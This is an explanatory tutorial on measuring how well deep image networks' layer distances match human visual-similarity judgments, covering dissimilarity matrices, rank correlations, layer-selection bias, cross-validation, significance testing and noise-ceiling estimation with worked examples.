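# How well deep networks match human judgments of visual similarity, and what the noise ceiling says about the gap

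## Human judgments, network layers and the dissimilarity matrix

A deep neural network for images is a program that passes a photograph through a series of stages, called layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Training on a large collection of images sets the program's internal weights. Many of the networks in this field were trained to name the object in a photograph or the person in a portrait, not to judge how alike two photographs look. Each layer still gives a measure of similarity, because the closer the numbers two images produce, the closer together the images are in that layer. Research on visual similarity measures how well these distances agree with people's judgments of how alike the images look, usually with a single correlation called the alignment score. "Alignment" here means only this agreement, not whether a system shares human values or goals.

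Psychologists have a practical interest in whether networks match human judgments, because they cannot observe mental representations directly. For decades they tested theories of how people form categories mostly on artificial material such as strings of binary digits and coloured shapes. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, asked whether networks could supply the missing representations for ordinary photographs. Vision scientists' interest is more theoretical, since a network that works from the image itself is a testable hypothesis about human vision. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained networks of the same design on different tasks. If training on one task produces better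 agreement with people than another, that is some evidence about what human face perception is tuned to do.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* that developers increasingly use models as a substitute for costly human ratings. This substitution fails wherever the model's measure of similarity differs from human judgments.

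### From a layer to a distance

An image's representation in a layer is the list of activity values that the image produces there, one per unit. In AlexNet and VGG, two image classifiers that Peterson and colleagues tested, the last hidden layer has 4,096 values. Earlier layers usually have a grid of values for each of many visual features, and researchers flatten these grids into one list before comparing images.

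Three ways of turning two lists into one dissimilarity are common:

- The squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers, Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².
- The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists, 1 − Σxᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖‖y‖), where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of x. It ignores the overall strength of the activity.
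- The correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation of the two lists. It also ignores their average level, and it runs from 0 for perfect correlation through 1 for none to 2 for perfectly opposite patterns.

Different measures of dissimilarity can disagree badly. For example, a toy layer with three units might produce (1, 2, 3) for image A, (2, 4, 6) for image B and (3, 2, 1) for image C.

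| Pair | Squared Euclidean | Cosine distance | One minus correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 8 | 0.29 | 2 |

A is closer to C than to B by squared Euclidean distance. A and B are identical by the other two measures, because B is the same pattern as A at double strength. The correlation distance between A and C is the largest possible.

The choice of distance measure often matters less in real layers. Peterson and colleagues measured similarity with the inner product, Σxᵢyᵢ, and found essentially the same results with Euclidean distance. Guo and colleagues used squared Euclidean distance throughout. *THINGSvision* (2021), a software package for extracting network activity, lets the user choose the measure. These examples don't show which measure is right for a given network, so an alignment score applies to a particular combination of layer and distance measure.

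Researchers say "dissimilarity" rather than "distance" because some of the measures they use are not distances in the mathematical sense, as Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. A distance must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from a to c by way of b can never be shorter than going directly. Squared Euclidean distance violates this rule. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, it is 1 for each of the two short steps, which add up to 2, but 4 for the direct route.

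### Four ways to ask people

The most direct task is to show people two images and ask them to rate how similar they are. Peterson and colleagues did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, using a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). They assembled six sets of 120 photographs, including animals, fruits and furniture. A set of n images contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, which is 7,140 pairs for 120 images. Every pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people. At two cents for four pairs, the payments came to a little over $2,100, so the main limit was people's patience rather than money. Participants gave at most 357 ratings each on average, so each resulting matrix combines the judgments of many people and doesn't describe any one person's.

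Pair rating has the advantage that each judgment is independent of the others, so the ratings can form any pattern. But Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) note in *Inverse MDS* that a rater's sense of the scale may drift over a long session, because the earlier judgments are no longer in view.

Their own proposal, multi-arrangement, has a person drag many images around an area on a screen, putting similar ones together and dissimilar ones apart. Each placement sets an image's distance to all the others at once, so the work grows more slowly than the number of pairs. (Sorting images into piles is quicker still, but it records only whether two images are in the same pile.) But a screen has only two dimensions, so it can't represent every set of distances accurately. Four images that all differ equally, for example, would have to sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. After arranging the full set, the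 person therefore arranges a series of subsets, chosen by an algorithm that favors images previously placed close together. Software then merges the arrangements into one matrix. The method can handle sets too large for one person to rate pair by pair, such as 96 object photographs, which form 4,560 pairs. However, the result depends partly on the assumptions in the algorithms that choose the subsets and merge the arrangements.

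In a third task, people place each pair of images as a single item on a line from similar to dissimilar. Kriegeskorte and Mur devised it mainly to check the other methods, and Guo and colleagues made it their main method. Their participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and placed them on a vertical axis, with "same person" at the bottom and "most dissimilar face pair in this trial" at the top. People judge each pair with the others in view, which should make their use of the scale more consistent. However, the task still requires one placement per pair, as pair rating does, and all the pairs in a trial must fit on the screen. Guo and colleagues therefore did not collect a full matrix. Each of their sets held 144 faces in 72 pairs, whereas a complete matrix for 144 faces would need 10,296 pairs. Because the top of the axis marked a different degree of dissimilarity on each screen, they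 scored each screen separately and averaged the scores.

In the odd-one-out task, which demands the least of participants, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The choice implies that the remaining two are more like each other than either is like the odd one, and it requires no rating scale. But each choice carries little information, and 100 images make 161,700 possible triples. Researchers can estimate a pair's similarity by counting how often people kept the pair together. With larger sets, they fit a model that gives every image a position and predicts the choices from the positions, which also provides estimates for pairs that nobody judged. The THINGS judgments, a large crowdsourced collection about photographs of everyday objects, come from this task. A network can perform the task too. Born and colleagues compute the similarity of the three possible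 pairs and treat the image outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. The score is the percentage of choices that match the human ones.

Kriegeskorte and Mur compared three similarity tasks (pair rating, the arrangement of pairs, and multi-arrangement) on a set of 12 shapes. Four people did each task twice, two to four days apart. All three tasks had a test-retest correlation of about 0.93. Pair rating and the arrangement of pairs correlated at 0.96 with each other, and multi-arrangement correlated with those two at between 0.85 and 0.89. This suggests that the tasks measure much the same thing, but the study covered only four people and 12 shapes, and photographs of real things can be alike in many more ways. A dissimilarity matrix with one fixed value per pair also can't represent the effects of context or direction on judgments. A cat and a dog may look more similar once a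 bird joins the set, and people may judge Korea to be more like China than China is like Korea.

### Two matrices and one correlation

That table is the dissimilarity matrix, often abbreviated to RDM. It has a row and a column for every image, and each cell holds the dissimilarity of one pair. Here is an invented example for four photographs, with human judgments on a scale from 0 (identical) to 10.

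| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| **Dog** | 2.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| **Car** | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Bus** | 9.0 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero, because an image does not differ from itself, and the upper triangle repeats the lower. Four images therefore give six values to compare. For this reason, Mur and colleagues correlated only the lower triangles of their matrices in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (2013). Including the zeros would inflate every model's agreement with the human judgments.

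A network layer yields a matrix of the same form, and comparing two such matrices by correlation is called representational similarity analysis, or RSA. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described it for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They faced the problem that nobody knows which unit of a model should match which neuron, or which point in a brain scan. Working out such a mapping generally takes a separate set of data, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit note in *Representational geometry* (2013). RSA does not need this mapping, because the rows and columns of a dissimilarity matrix stand for images whatever system produced the entries. The case for RSA is even clearer with human judgments, which supply only dissimilarities and no units to match.

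Suppose a layer gives the squared Euclidean distances below for the same photographs. The table lists the six pairs from most to least similar, as judged by people.

| Pair | Human judgment | Human rank | Network distance | Network rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bus | 1.5 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat, dog | 2.5 | 2 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, car | 7.0 | 3 | 90 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat, car | 7.5 | 4 | 110 | 4 | 0 |
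| Dog, bus | 8.5 | 5 | 180 | 6 | 1 |
| Cat, bus | 9.0 | 6 | 160 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, when there are no ties, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. Here the squared differences for the six pairs add up to 4, so the score is 1 − 24/210, or 0.886. The network's ranking differs from the human ranking only by two swaps between neighbours, each of which lowers the score by 0.057. Whether 0.886 is good depends on how closely people agree with one another, which the noise ceiling estimates.

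### Why ranks, and what to do about ties

The Pearson correlation for the raw numbers in the table is 0.92. Taking the square root of every network distance, which converts squared Euclidean distance to Euclidean distance, raises it to 0.95, even though the layer is the same. Spearman's correlation stays at 0.886 because the order of the pairs doesn't change.

The main argument for comparing dissimilarity matrices by rank is that no theory predicts that doubling a distance inside a network should double the dissimilarity a person reports. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends assuming only that a model predicts the order of the dissimilarities. Schütt and colleagues describe stricter alternatives, the strictest of which requires a model to match the dissimilarities themselves. Cosine similarity between the matrices ignores a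 difference of scale, and Pearson's correlation also ignores a shifted zero point. Rank correlation ignores any distortion that preserves the order, so a model that gets the order right but the proportions badly wrong still gets a perfect score. Guo and colleagues deliberately accept this loss of information because it lets them compare networks and people without fitting extra parameters.

Ties cause a subtler problem, because Spearman's correlation can penalize a model less for tying pairs than for putting some of them in the wrong order. Consider a crude model that distinguishes only animals from vehicles. It gives the two within-category pairs one low value and the four mixed pairs one high value. Ties share their average rank, so its ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and its Spearman correlation with the human order is 0.83. A finer model ranks the same pairs 1, 2, 5, 3, 6 and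 4. It also separates within-category pairs from mixed ones, and it gets half of the comparisons among the mixed pairs right, where the crude model makes no prediction. Yet its correlation is only 0.71.

Kendall's tau-a handles this better. It is the number of pairs of matrix entries that the model orders correctly, minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs (15 for six entries). Ties add nothing to the numerator but still count in the total. The crude model now scores 8/15, or 0.53, and the finer one scores (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60.

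The same reversal appeared in a simulation by Nili and colleagues, who generated data for 12 artificial subjects from a known model of 92 images. The true model scored higher than every other model on tau-a, but two categorical models scored significantly higher than it on Spearman's coefficient. They therefore recommend tau-a whenever some of the models predict ties, and consider Spearman's coefficient a good alternative when none do. Jozwik and colleagues followed that advice in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017), which compared how well category models and networks explain human similarity judgments.

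Tau-a is slow to compute for large matrices, so Schütt and colleagues now prefer rho-a, a variant of Spearman's coefficient that equals the average score over all random ways of breaking the ties. In the example, rho-a is 0.69 for the crude model and 0.71 for the finer model, so it also corrects the order. Guo and colleagues treat ties in the same way.

Standard significance tests for correlations assume independent observations. The six entries in the example are not independent, because the cat appears in three of them and one odd photograph can affect a whole row. Mur and colleagues instead shuffled the image labels of one matrix 10,000 times and checked how often the resulting correlation was as high as the original. Four images allow only 24 orderings of the labels, so the p-value could not fall below 1 in 24 even for a perfect match. The toolbox by Nili and colleagues requires at least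 20 images for this test.

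## Scoring a network by its most predictive layer

A dissimilarity matrix describes only one layer of a network. Guo and colleagues built all six of their face networks on VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole image, while each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from the entire layer before it. Comparing every layer of one of these networks with human judgments gives 16 alignment scores, and no theory predicts which layer should match people best.

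Brain researchers had the same problem earlier. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared an eight-layer network with responses in human inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the brain's visual pathway. They reported that the best-performing layer, layer 7, had a tau-a of 0.24. The best layer also depends on what the network is compared with. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) tested the layers of an object classifier against recordings from macaques. Layers in the first half of the network better predicted responses in V4, an intermediate visual area, while later layers better predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex. A researcher who chooses one layer beforehand may therefore choose badly and give a good network a low score.

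### Why the highest of 16 scores is too high

The score of a network's best layer tends to be an overestimate, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. Suppose that all 16 layers of a network would score exactly 0.40 with unlimited data, but each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 16 such errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations above zero, so the expected score of the best layer is 0.40 + 1.77 × 0.05, or about 0.49.

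This selection bias grows with the number of layers, which gives deeper networks an unfair advantage over shallower ones. With seven equally good layers, the expected maximum would be 0.47.

The bias from choosing the highest-scoring layer is largest when the layers' errors are independent. But each layer takes its input from the one before, and all are scored against the same judgments, so a sample that happens to inflate one layer's score tends to inflate its neighbours' scores too. If the errors of every pair of layers correlate at r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), because the error that all layers share doesn't affect which one scores highest. At r = 0.9, the expected maximum falls from 0.49 to 0.43. Collecting four times as many independent observations would also halve both the errors and the bias.

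### Choosing the layer on some people and scoring it on another

Guo and colleagues avoid part of this bias with leave-one-participant-out cross-validation. Twelve participants judged each set of 72 face pairs, and every participant did each of the 12 trials twice. The procedure for one network and one image set is as follows:

1. Average the heights at which a participant placed each pair in the two showings of a trial, and rank the six pairs by the result.
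2. Rank the same six pairs by their squared Euclidean distance in one layer, and compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.
3. Average the correlations over the 12 trials. Do this for every layer and every participant.
4. Set one participant aside, and find the layer with the highest average score among the other 11.
5. Record that layer's score for the participant set aside.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each participant, and average the 12 recorded scores.

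As a formula, the score of layer ℓ for participant p is

ψ(p, ℓ) = (1/T) Σₜ ρ(yₚₜ, dₗₜ)

where yₚₜ holds the participant's six judgments in trial t, dₗₜ holds the six distances in the layer, ρ is Spearman's correlation and T is the number of trials. The layer for participant p is the one that maximizes the average of ψ(q, ℓ) over all the other participants q. If ℓ*(p) stands for that layer, the network's score is the average of ψ(p, ℓ*(p)) over all participants.

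Here is an invented example with two layers and four participants.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Layer 12 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Layer 10 has the higher average only because of participant 1. Among the other three people, layer 12 averages 0.393 and layer 10 averages 0.373, so layer 12 is selected when participant 1 is held out. Participant 1 therefore contributes 0.34, the score for layer 12, instead of 0.48, the score for layer 10. Layer 10 is selected in the other three rounds, which contribute 0.38, 0.36 and 0.38. The cross-validated score is the average of the four rounds, 0.365, compared with 0.40 for reporting the best layer.

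In this example the score is lower than either layer's average, which can happen in a small sample. If the layers are equally good, the method gives the right score on average, as long as all the error comes from differences between participants. If one layer really is better than the rest, the method slightly underestimates its score, because using 11 people's judgments to choose the layer will sometimes select a different one.

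### New people, same images

The condition about the source of the error matters because all 12 participants judged the same 72 pairs of faces. A layer may happen to order those pairs as people do without doing so for other faces, and testing it on held-out participants would not reveal this.

In the example of the 16 equal layers, suppose the choice of images contributes an error with a standard deviation of 0.04 and the choice of people contributes one of 0.03. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is still 0.05. Picking the layer with the highest score raises the expected score by 0.088. The images account for 64% of the variance, and so for 64% of this increase. Testing on a new person removes only the other 36%, so the expected score is still about 0.46. That would fairly describe how well the chosen layer does on those 72 pairs, but it would overestimate how well the layer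 does on faces in general.

Guo and colleagues used 12 different image sets in each condition, which makes the average score more stable, but they chose the layer separately within each set, so averaging over sets doesn't remove this part of the bias. All six networks have the same 16 layers, so the bias probably affects their ranking less than it affects how close they appear to the noise ceiling.

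The alternative is to choose the layer on one group of images and score it on another. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) took this approach in studying how the number of training categories affects alignment. The human data came from the THINGS odd-one-out judgments, about 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. Earlier researchers had fitted these choices with a model that describes each of 1,854 object concepts by 66 numbers. For the networks, Mehta and Bonner averaged each layer's activity over all the photographs of a concept.

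They then randomly divided the concepts into two groups, choosing the layer on 370 concepts and scoring it on the other 1,484. All photographs of a concept went to the same group, so the score could not benefit from having a picture of a gorilla in each. The selection group contains 68,265 pairs and the scoring group 1,100,386. They did not use the 549,080 pairs that combine a concept from each group.

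This split removes the advantage of a chance match to particular concepts, but it doesn't test new people. The same pool of participants supplied the judgments on both sides, and Mehta and Bonner state that their procedure is not leave-one-participant-out. With over 12,000 participants, this is probably a small problem for predicting the average judgment of similar people, but it would be a large one for a laboratory study of a dozen. A random split also doesn't test a different kind of image, since both groups come from the same collection.

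### Splitting both at once

Schütt and colleagues recommend holding out people and images at the same time. In their terms, a network with a free choice of layer is a "selection model", meaning a set of candidate matrices from which one is chosen using the data. Each round uses the training group's judgments of the training images to choose the layer, then scores that layer against the held-out people's judgments of pairs in which both images are new.

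The second requirement leaves few pairs for testing. With 40 images divided into five groups of eight, each test group has only 28 pairs. The five rounds together cover 140 of the 780 pairs, so the result depends noticeably on how the images are grouped. Schütt and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with different random divisions and correct for the variation that the divisions add. They use two groups for small sets and five for 40 images or more, numbers they describe as ad hoc. The method needs at least six images.

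Designs that collect separate pairs instead of a full matrix lose far fewer comparisons when the data are split. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, no face appears in two pairs, so one could choose the layer on some trials and score it on others without discarding any comparisons.

Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) used a similar design in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, with 26 people placing 232 pairs of faces on a large touchscreen. They fitted an S-shaped curve to convert a model's distances into predicted judgments, and fitted weights to combine all their models. In both cases, they fitted on some of the people and pairs and tested on others. They represented each network by its highest-performing layer. Choosing that layer is also a form of fitting, so it should likewise be done on separate data from the test.

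### Scores for individuals and scores for the group

Alignment scores also depend on whether researchers average across participants before or after computing the correlation. Guo and colleagues correlate a network with each participant and then average the results, as do Schütt and colleagues. The other option is to average the judgments first and correlate the network with that average. This is the only possibility when each person has judged just a few pairs, as in the ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected.

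The second method gives higher numbers. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each person, which no model could predict for everyone. For Pearson's correlation the relationship is exact if each person's judgments have the same mean and spread before averaging:

group score = average individual score / √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between two people's judgments. The 26 participants in Jozwik and colleagues' study agreed unusually well, with an r of 0.80. The divisor is then 0.90, so an average individual score of 0.70 would become a group score of 0.78. With 12 people and an r of 0.30, the divisor is 0.60, and an average individual score of 0.40 would become a group score of 0.67.

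The divisor depends only on the people, so it is the same for every network and doesn't change their ranking. But it makes scores from different studies hard to compare. A study that reports 0.67 may have found no better agreement than one that reports 0.40. Individual scores measure how well a network predicts one person, and group scores measure how well it predicts what people have in common. Only individual scores show how much the result varies from person to person, which many statistical tests require.

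### Is one network really better than another?

The simplest tests take the difference between two models' scores for each participant. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, ranks these differences by size and checks whether those in favor of one model outweigh the others. Jozwik and colleagues used it to show that a curve fit the relation between model distances and human judgments better than a straight line did.

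A test of this kind treats the people as a random sample but the images as fixed. Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers use it to draw conclusions about images in general. They created two models that were equally good over 1,000 images and ran simulated experiments with random subsets of them. A valid test would find a difference in at most 5% of such experiments. Tests that accounted only for variation among people found one in up to 60%, and the rate grew with the number of participants. In any small subset, one model is ahead by chance, and because every participant sees the same images, adding participants only makes that lead look more certain.

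Bootstrapping over images addresses this. The analyst randomly draws a new set from the original images, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores, repeating this a thousand times or more to see how much they vary. When an image comes up twice, the analyst leaves out its pair with itself, just as one leaves out the zeros on the diagonal of a matrix. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used this method to compare layer 7 of their network with the best model that lacked large-scale training on labelled images. The difference, 0.24 against 0.17, was significant.

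Mehta and Bonner resample concepts in the same way and use the same draws for both networks in a comparison. However, their confidence intervals treat the chosen layer as fixed, so they omit the variation that arises when the best layer differs between training runs. They trained each of their main networks three times from different random starting weights, and one of the three conventional 1,000-category networks had a later best layer than the other two, which widened the spread of the three networks' alignment scores.

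Schütt and colleagues found that resampling both people and images, to generalize to new people and new images together, counts the measurement noise three times. If people, images and noise each contribute a variance of 1, the true variance of the score is 3, but this double bootstrap gives 5. Their correction also resamples people alone and images alone. Each of these single bootstraps gives 2 because it includes the noise once. Doubling the sum of the single results and then subtracting the double bootstrap's result gives the correct variance, 2 × (2 + 2) − 5 = 3. In their simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least about 20 people and 40 images.

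Guo and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates differences between networks from differences between participants and trials. It does this by giving each participant and each trial a separate baseline, since some people are more erratic than others and some trials are harder for every network. Each observation is the correlation between one network and one participant in one trial, converted to Fisher's z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)). On this scale, an increase of 0.10 takes a correlation from 0.40 to 0.48. The researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons, because six networks form 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false positives on average if all the networks were equal.

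They tried versions of the regression in which the differences between networks could also vary, but these failed to converge or gave unstable estimates. Without that variation, the regression cannot represent a trial whose faces happen to favor one network. It then counts the 12 people who judged that trial as separate evidence for the network, much as in the simulation by Schütt and colleagues, so the p-values may be too small as evidence about new faces. But each condition had 144 different trials, which sample faces far more broadly than a single set would.

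### What a best layer says about human vision

Guo and colleagues found that the most predictive layer varied with the faces being compared, which is evidence against treating it as the stage of the network that corresponds to human perception of similarity. With computer-generated faces seen from the front, convolutional layers in the middle of the network matched people best. When the heads were turned, those layers did worse, and the best layers were early in some networks and late in others. With photorealistic faces, late layers were best in the two networks that performed well overall. Guo and colleagues conclude that no single layer of these networks can be the space in which people judge similarity, and suggest that people may draw on both low-level and high-level features.

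Similar experiments can produce different best layers. Jozwik and colleagues used the same face generator and 16-layer network design as Guo and colleagues, and also showed frontal faces, but found that agreement with people peaked in the late convolutional layers. They sampled faces at a wide range of distances from the average face, including some that looked slightly like caricatures, while Guo and colleagues drew faces at random or optimized them to separate the models. The choice of faces may explain the difference, though the networks also differed in training and image resolution. Neighbouring layers often have similar scores, so a shift from one to the next would mean little.

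The most predictive layer can be the wrong one even when the right one is among the candidates. Schütt and colleagues simulated brain data from a known layer of AlexNet, with each measurement blending the activity of many units, as a brain scan does. Analyses that ignored the blending systematically selected a different layer. Something similar could happen with similarity judgments. An unknown process determines how a person's visual representation leads them to place a pair on the screen, and it may weight some features much more than others, whereas plain distances in a layer weight every unit equally.

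Finding which training task produces the most human-like network doesn't require knowing which layer is the right one. Guo and colleagues treat the layer as a "nuisance parameter", a quantity that they have to set but don't aim to learn about. A good score means that some layer of the network orders the pairs much as people do. A good score pooled across all their conditions means less, because the chosen layer may differ from one image set to the next, and possibly no single layer would reach the pooled score.

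## The noise ceiling: how it is estimated and what it limits

The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score that a perfect model of people's shared judgments would reach on the same data. People disagree about which images look alike, and the same person gives somewhat different answers on different days, so no single set of predictions can correlate perfectly with everyone. Without an estimate of the ceiling, we can't tell whether a network that scores 0.40 against individual participants is missing most of what people see or is about as good as any model could be. The ceiling is a percentage of matching choices for odd-one-out tasks (67.8% for the THINGS judgments) and a correlation for dissimilarity matrices.

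Nobody knows the perfect model, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds on its score, following a method that Nili and colleagues described for brain recordings. The upper bound is the average correlation between each participant's matrix and the mean matrix of all participants. The lower bound is calculated the same way, except that the mean excludes the participant being compared.

### The best possible matrix for a group of people

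For any set of participants, one matrix has the highest average correlation with them, and no network can beat it on those data. Finding it takes no search. Write each participant's dissimilarities as a list, replace them with their ranks, subtract the mean rank, and rescale the list so that its squared entries add up to 1. Call the result zₚ for participant p. If a model's list, c, goes through the same steps, Spearman's correlation between the model and the participant is the inner product c·zₚ. The average over n participants is

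(1/n) Σₚ c·zₚ = c·z̄

where z̄ is the mean of the participants' lists. Among lists of a fixed length, the one with the largest inner product with z̄ points in the same direction as z̄. The mean of the rank-transformed judgments is therefore the best possible predictor, and its average correlation with the participants equals the length of z̄.

Nili and colleagues reach the same result geometrically. The squared distance between two such lists is 2(1 − ρ), so a high average correlation means a low average squared distance. The mean of a set of points has the lowest average squared distance to them. They describe the best matrix as the center of the cloud of individual matrices.

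Each participant's judgments have to be ranked before they are averaged. Spearman's correlation gives every participant equal weight, but a mean of the raw judgments would give more weight to people who use the whole scale than to people who stay near the middle.

In this invented example, three participants rank four pairs of images from most to least similar.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Correlation with mean of all three | Correlation with mean of other two |
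|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.747 | 0.447 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.664 | 0.316 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 0.803 | 0.584 |

The lower and upper bounds of the noise ceiling are 0.584 and 0.803. The upper bound uses the mean ranks in the bottom row, which are not whole numbers. Converting them to 1, 2, 3 and 4 lowers the average correlation to 0.800, the highest that any model ranking the four pairs without ties can reach. The 0.803 limit also covers models with ties.

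Other measures require different preparation. Pearson's correlation requires standardizing each person's raw values instead of their ranks, and cosine similarity requires only rescaling each list to length 1. Kendall's tau-a has no formula for the exact ceiling. Nili and colleagues start from the average ranks and improve on them step by step, while the newer software by Schütt and colleagues uses the average ranks as an approximation. Schütt and colleagues prefer rho-a partly because its ceiling can be computed exactly.

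### Why the true score lies between the bounds

The upper bound is too high because the mean includes each participant's own ranks. In the example, those ranks make up a third of the mean, and they include slips and personal quirks that a model of the shared judgments would not contain. Leaving the participant out removes this advantage, but the mean of the other two is only a rough estimate of what people share, because it contains their slips and quirks. It therefore predicts the third person less well than a perfect model would.

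Schütt and colleagues describe the bounds as two scores for the same model, which has a free parameter for every pair of images. The upper bound is the model's score on the people it was fitted to, and the lower bound is its score on a new person. No fixed matrix can score above the upper bound on the same data. The lower bound holds only on average, so a perfect model could fall below it by chance in a small sample.

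The size of both errors is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that everyone's standardized judgments have the form

judgments = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × individual part

where the shared part is the same for everyone, and the individual parts are unrelated to it and to each other. Any two people's judgments then correlate at r. The expected scores, for a large number of image pairs, are:

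- **Perfect model:** √r. The perfect model is the shared part, and √r is its weight in each person's judgments.
- **Upper bound:** √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n). This is the standard deviation of the mean of n people's judgments, which contains n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of r, all divided by n².
- **Lower bound:** r√((n − 1) / (1 + (n − 2)r)). A person's covariance with the mean of the others is r, and the standard deviation of that mean is √((1 + (n − 2)r) / (n − 1)).

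With an r of 0.36, the bounds close in on the true value as the number of participants grows.

| Participants | Lower bound | Perfect model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.721 |
| 12 | 0.557 | 0.600 | 0.643 |
| 100 | 0.595 | 0.600 | 0.605 |

A model can correlate at 0.60 with people who correlate at only 0.36 with each other, because each person's judgments have an individual part that others don't share. When two people are compared, both individual parts lower the correlation, whereas a perfect model has no individual part. A network can therefore predict a person better than another person does without being superhuman, and it may still be well below the ceiling.

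The upper bound can also be well above zero when people's responses have nothing in common. If people answer at random, r is 0 and the formula gives 1/√n, which is 0.289 for 12 people and 0.128 for 61. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, observed this in recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of 61 people who viewed street scenes. Before each picture appeared, when the signals could not yet depend on it, the upper bound averaged 0.128 and the lower bound 0.000.

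### What "75% of the ceiling" can mean

Suppose a network has an average correlation of 0.45 with the 12 people in the simple case. Depending on the convention, the same result can appear as any of the following:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Score divided by the upper bound, 0.45 / 0.643 | 70% |
| Score divided by the perfect model's score, 0.45 / 0.600 | 75% |
| Score divided by the lower bound, 0.45 / 0.557 | 81% |
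| Squared score divided by the perfect model's squared score, 0.2025 / 0.36 | 56% |

The network's predictions correlate at 0.75 with the shared part of the judgments, so they account for 0.75², or 56%, of that part's variance. Squaring makes any model below the ceiling look worse, and the difference is large for weak models. A model whose correlation is 50% of the ceiling accounts for 25% of the shared variance.

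Researchers use several of these conventions. Tan and Deng divide by the lower bound because noise inflates the upper one. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) divides squared correlations by the average of the two squared bounds, which was 0.16 in its brain data. In the simple case, that average is 0.362, very close to the correct 0.36. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) plots the lower bound but does not divide by it.

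Papers also use different names for the same estimate. Nili and colleagues call the leave-one-out average a lower bound, while Ritchie (2022) describes it as a point estimate of the noise ceiling and hence of an upper bound on performance. Both descriptions make sense, since the average is a low estimate of a model's highest expected score, but a reader who sees only "upper bound" could easily mistake it for what Nili and colleagues call the upper bound.

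For Pearson's correlation, dividing a network's average correlation with individual people by the upper bound gives its correlation with the group average. A network at 70% of the upper bound therefore correlates at 0.70 with the group average. Even a perfect model would not reach 100%, because an average over 12 people still contains some of what is particular to each person.

### Correcting for the unreliability of the judgments

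A different approach avoids choosing a bound by estimating the reliability of the averaged judgments, which is the proportion of their variance that would recur if the measurements were repeated. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a tutorial, derives the ceiling from this reliability. The best prediction for each item is the value that its measurements would average to in the long run. The correlation between these long-run values and the actual measurements is the square root of the reliability, so that is the highest correlation any model can be expected to reach.

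Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the data. This is especially useful for crowdsourced ratings, where each person has judged too few pairs to have a matrix of their own. Suppose that each pair of images has ten ratings, and that single ratings of the same pair correlate at 0.36:

1. Divide the ten ratings of each pair randomly into two groups of five, and average each group.
2. Correlate the two sets of averages across pairs. The expected result here is 0.738, the reliability of an average of five ratings.
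3. Convert this to the reliability of all ten ratings with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2h / (1 + h), where h is the correlation between the halves. The result is 0.849.
4. Take the square root, which gives a ceiling of 0.921 for a model's correlation with the averaged ratings.
5. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

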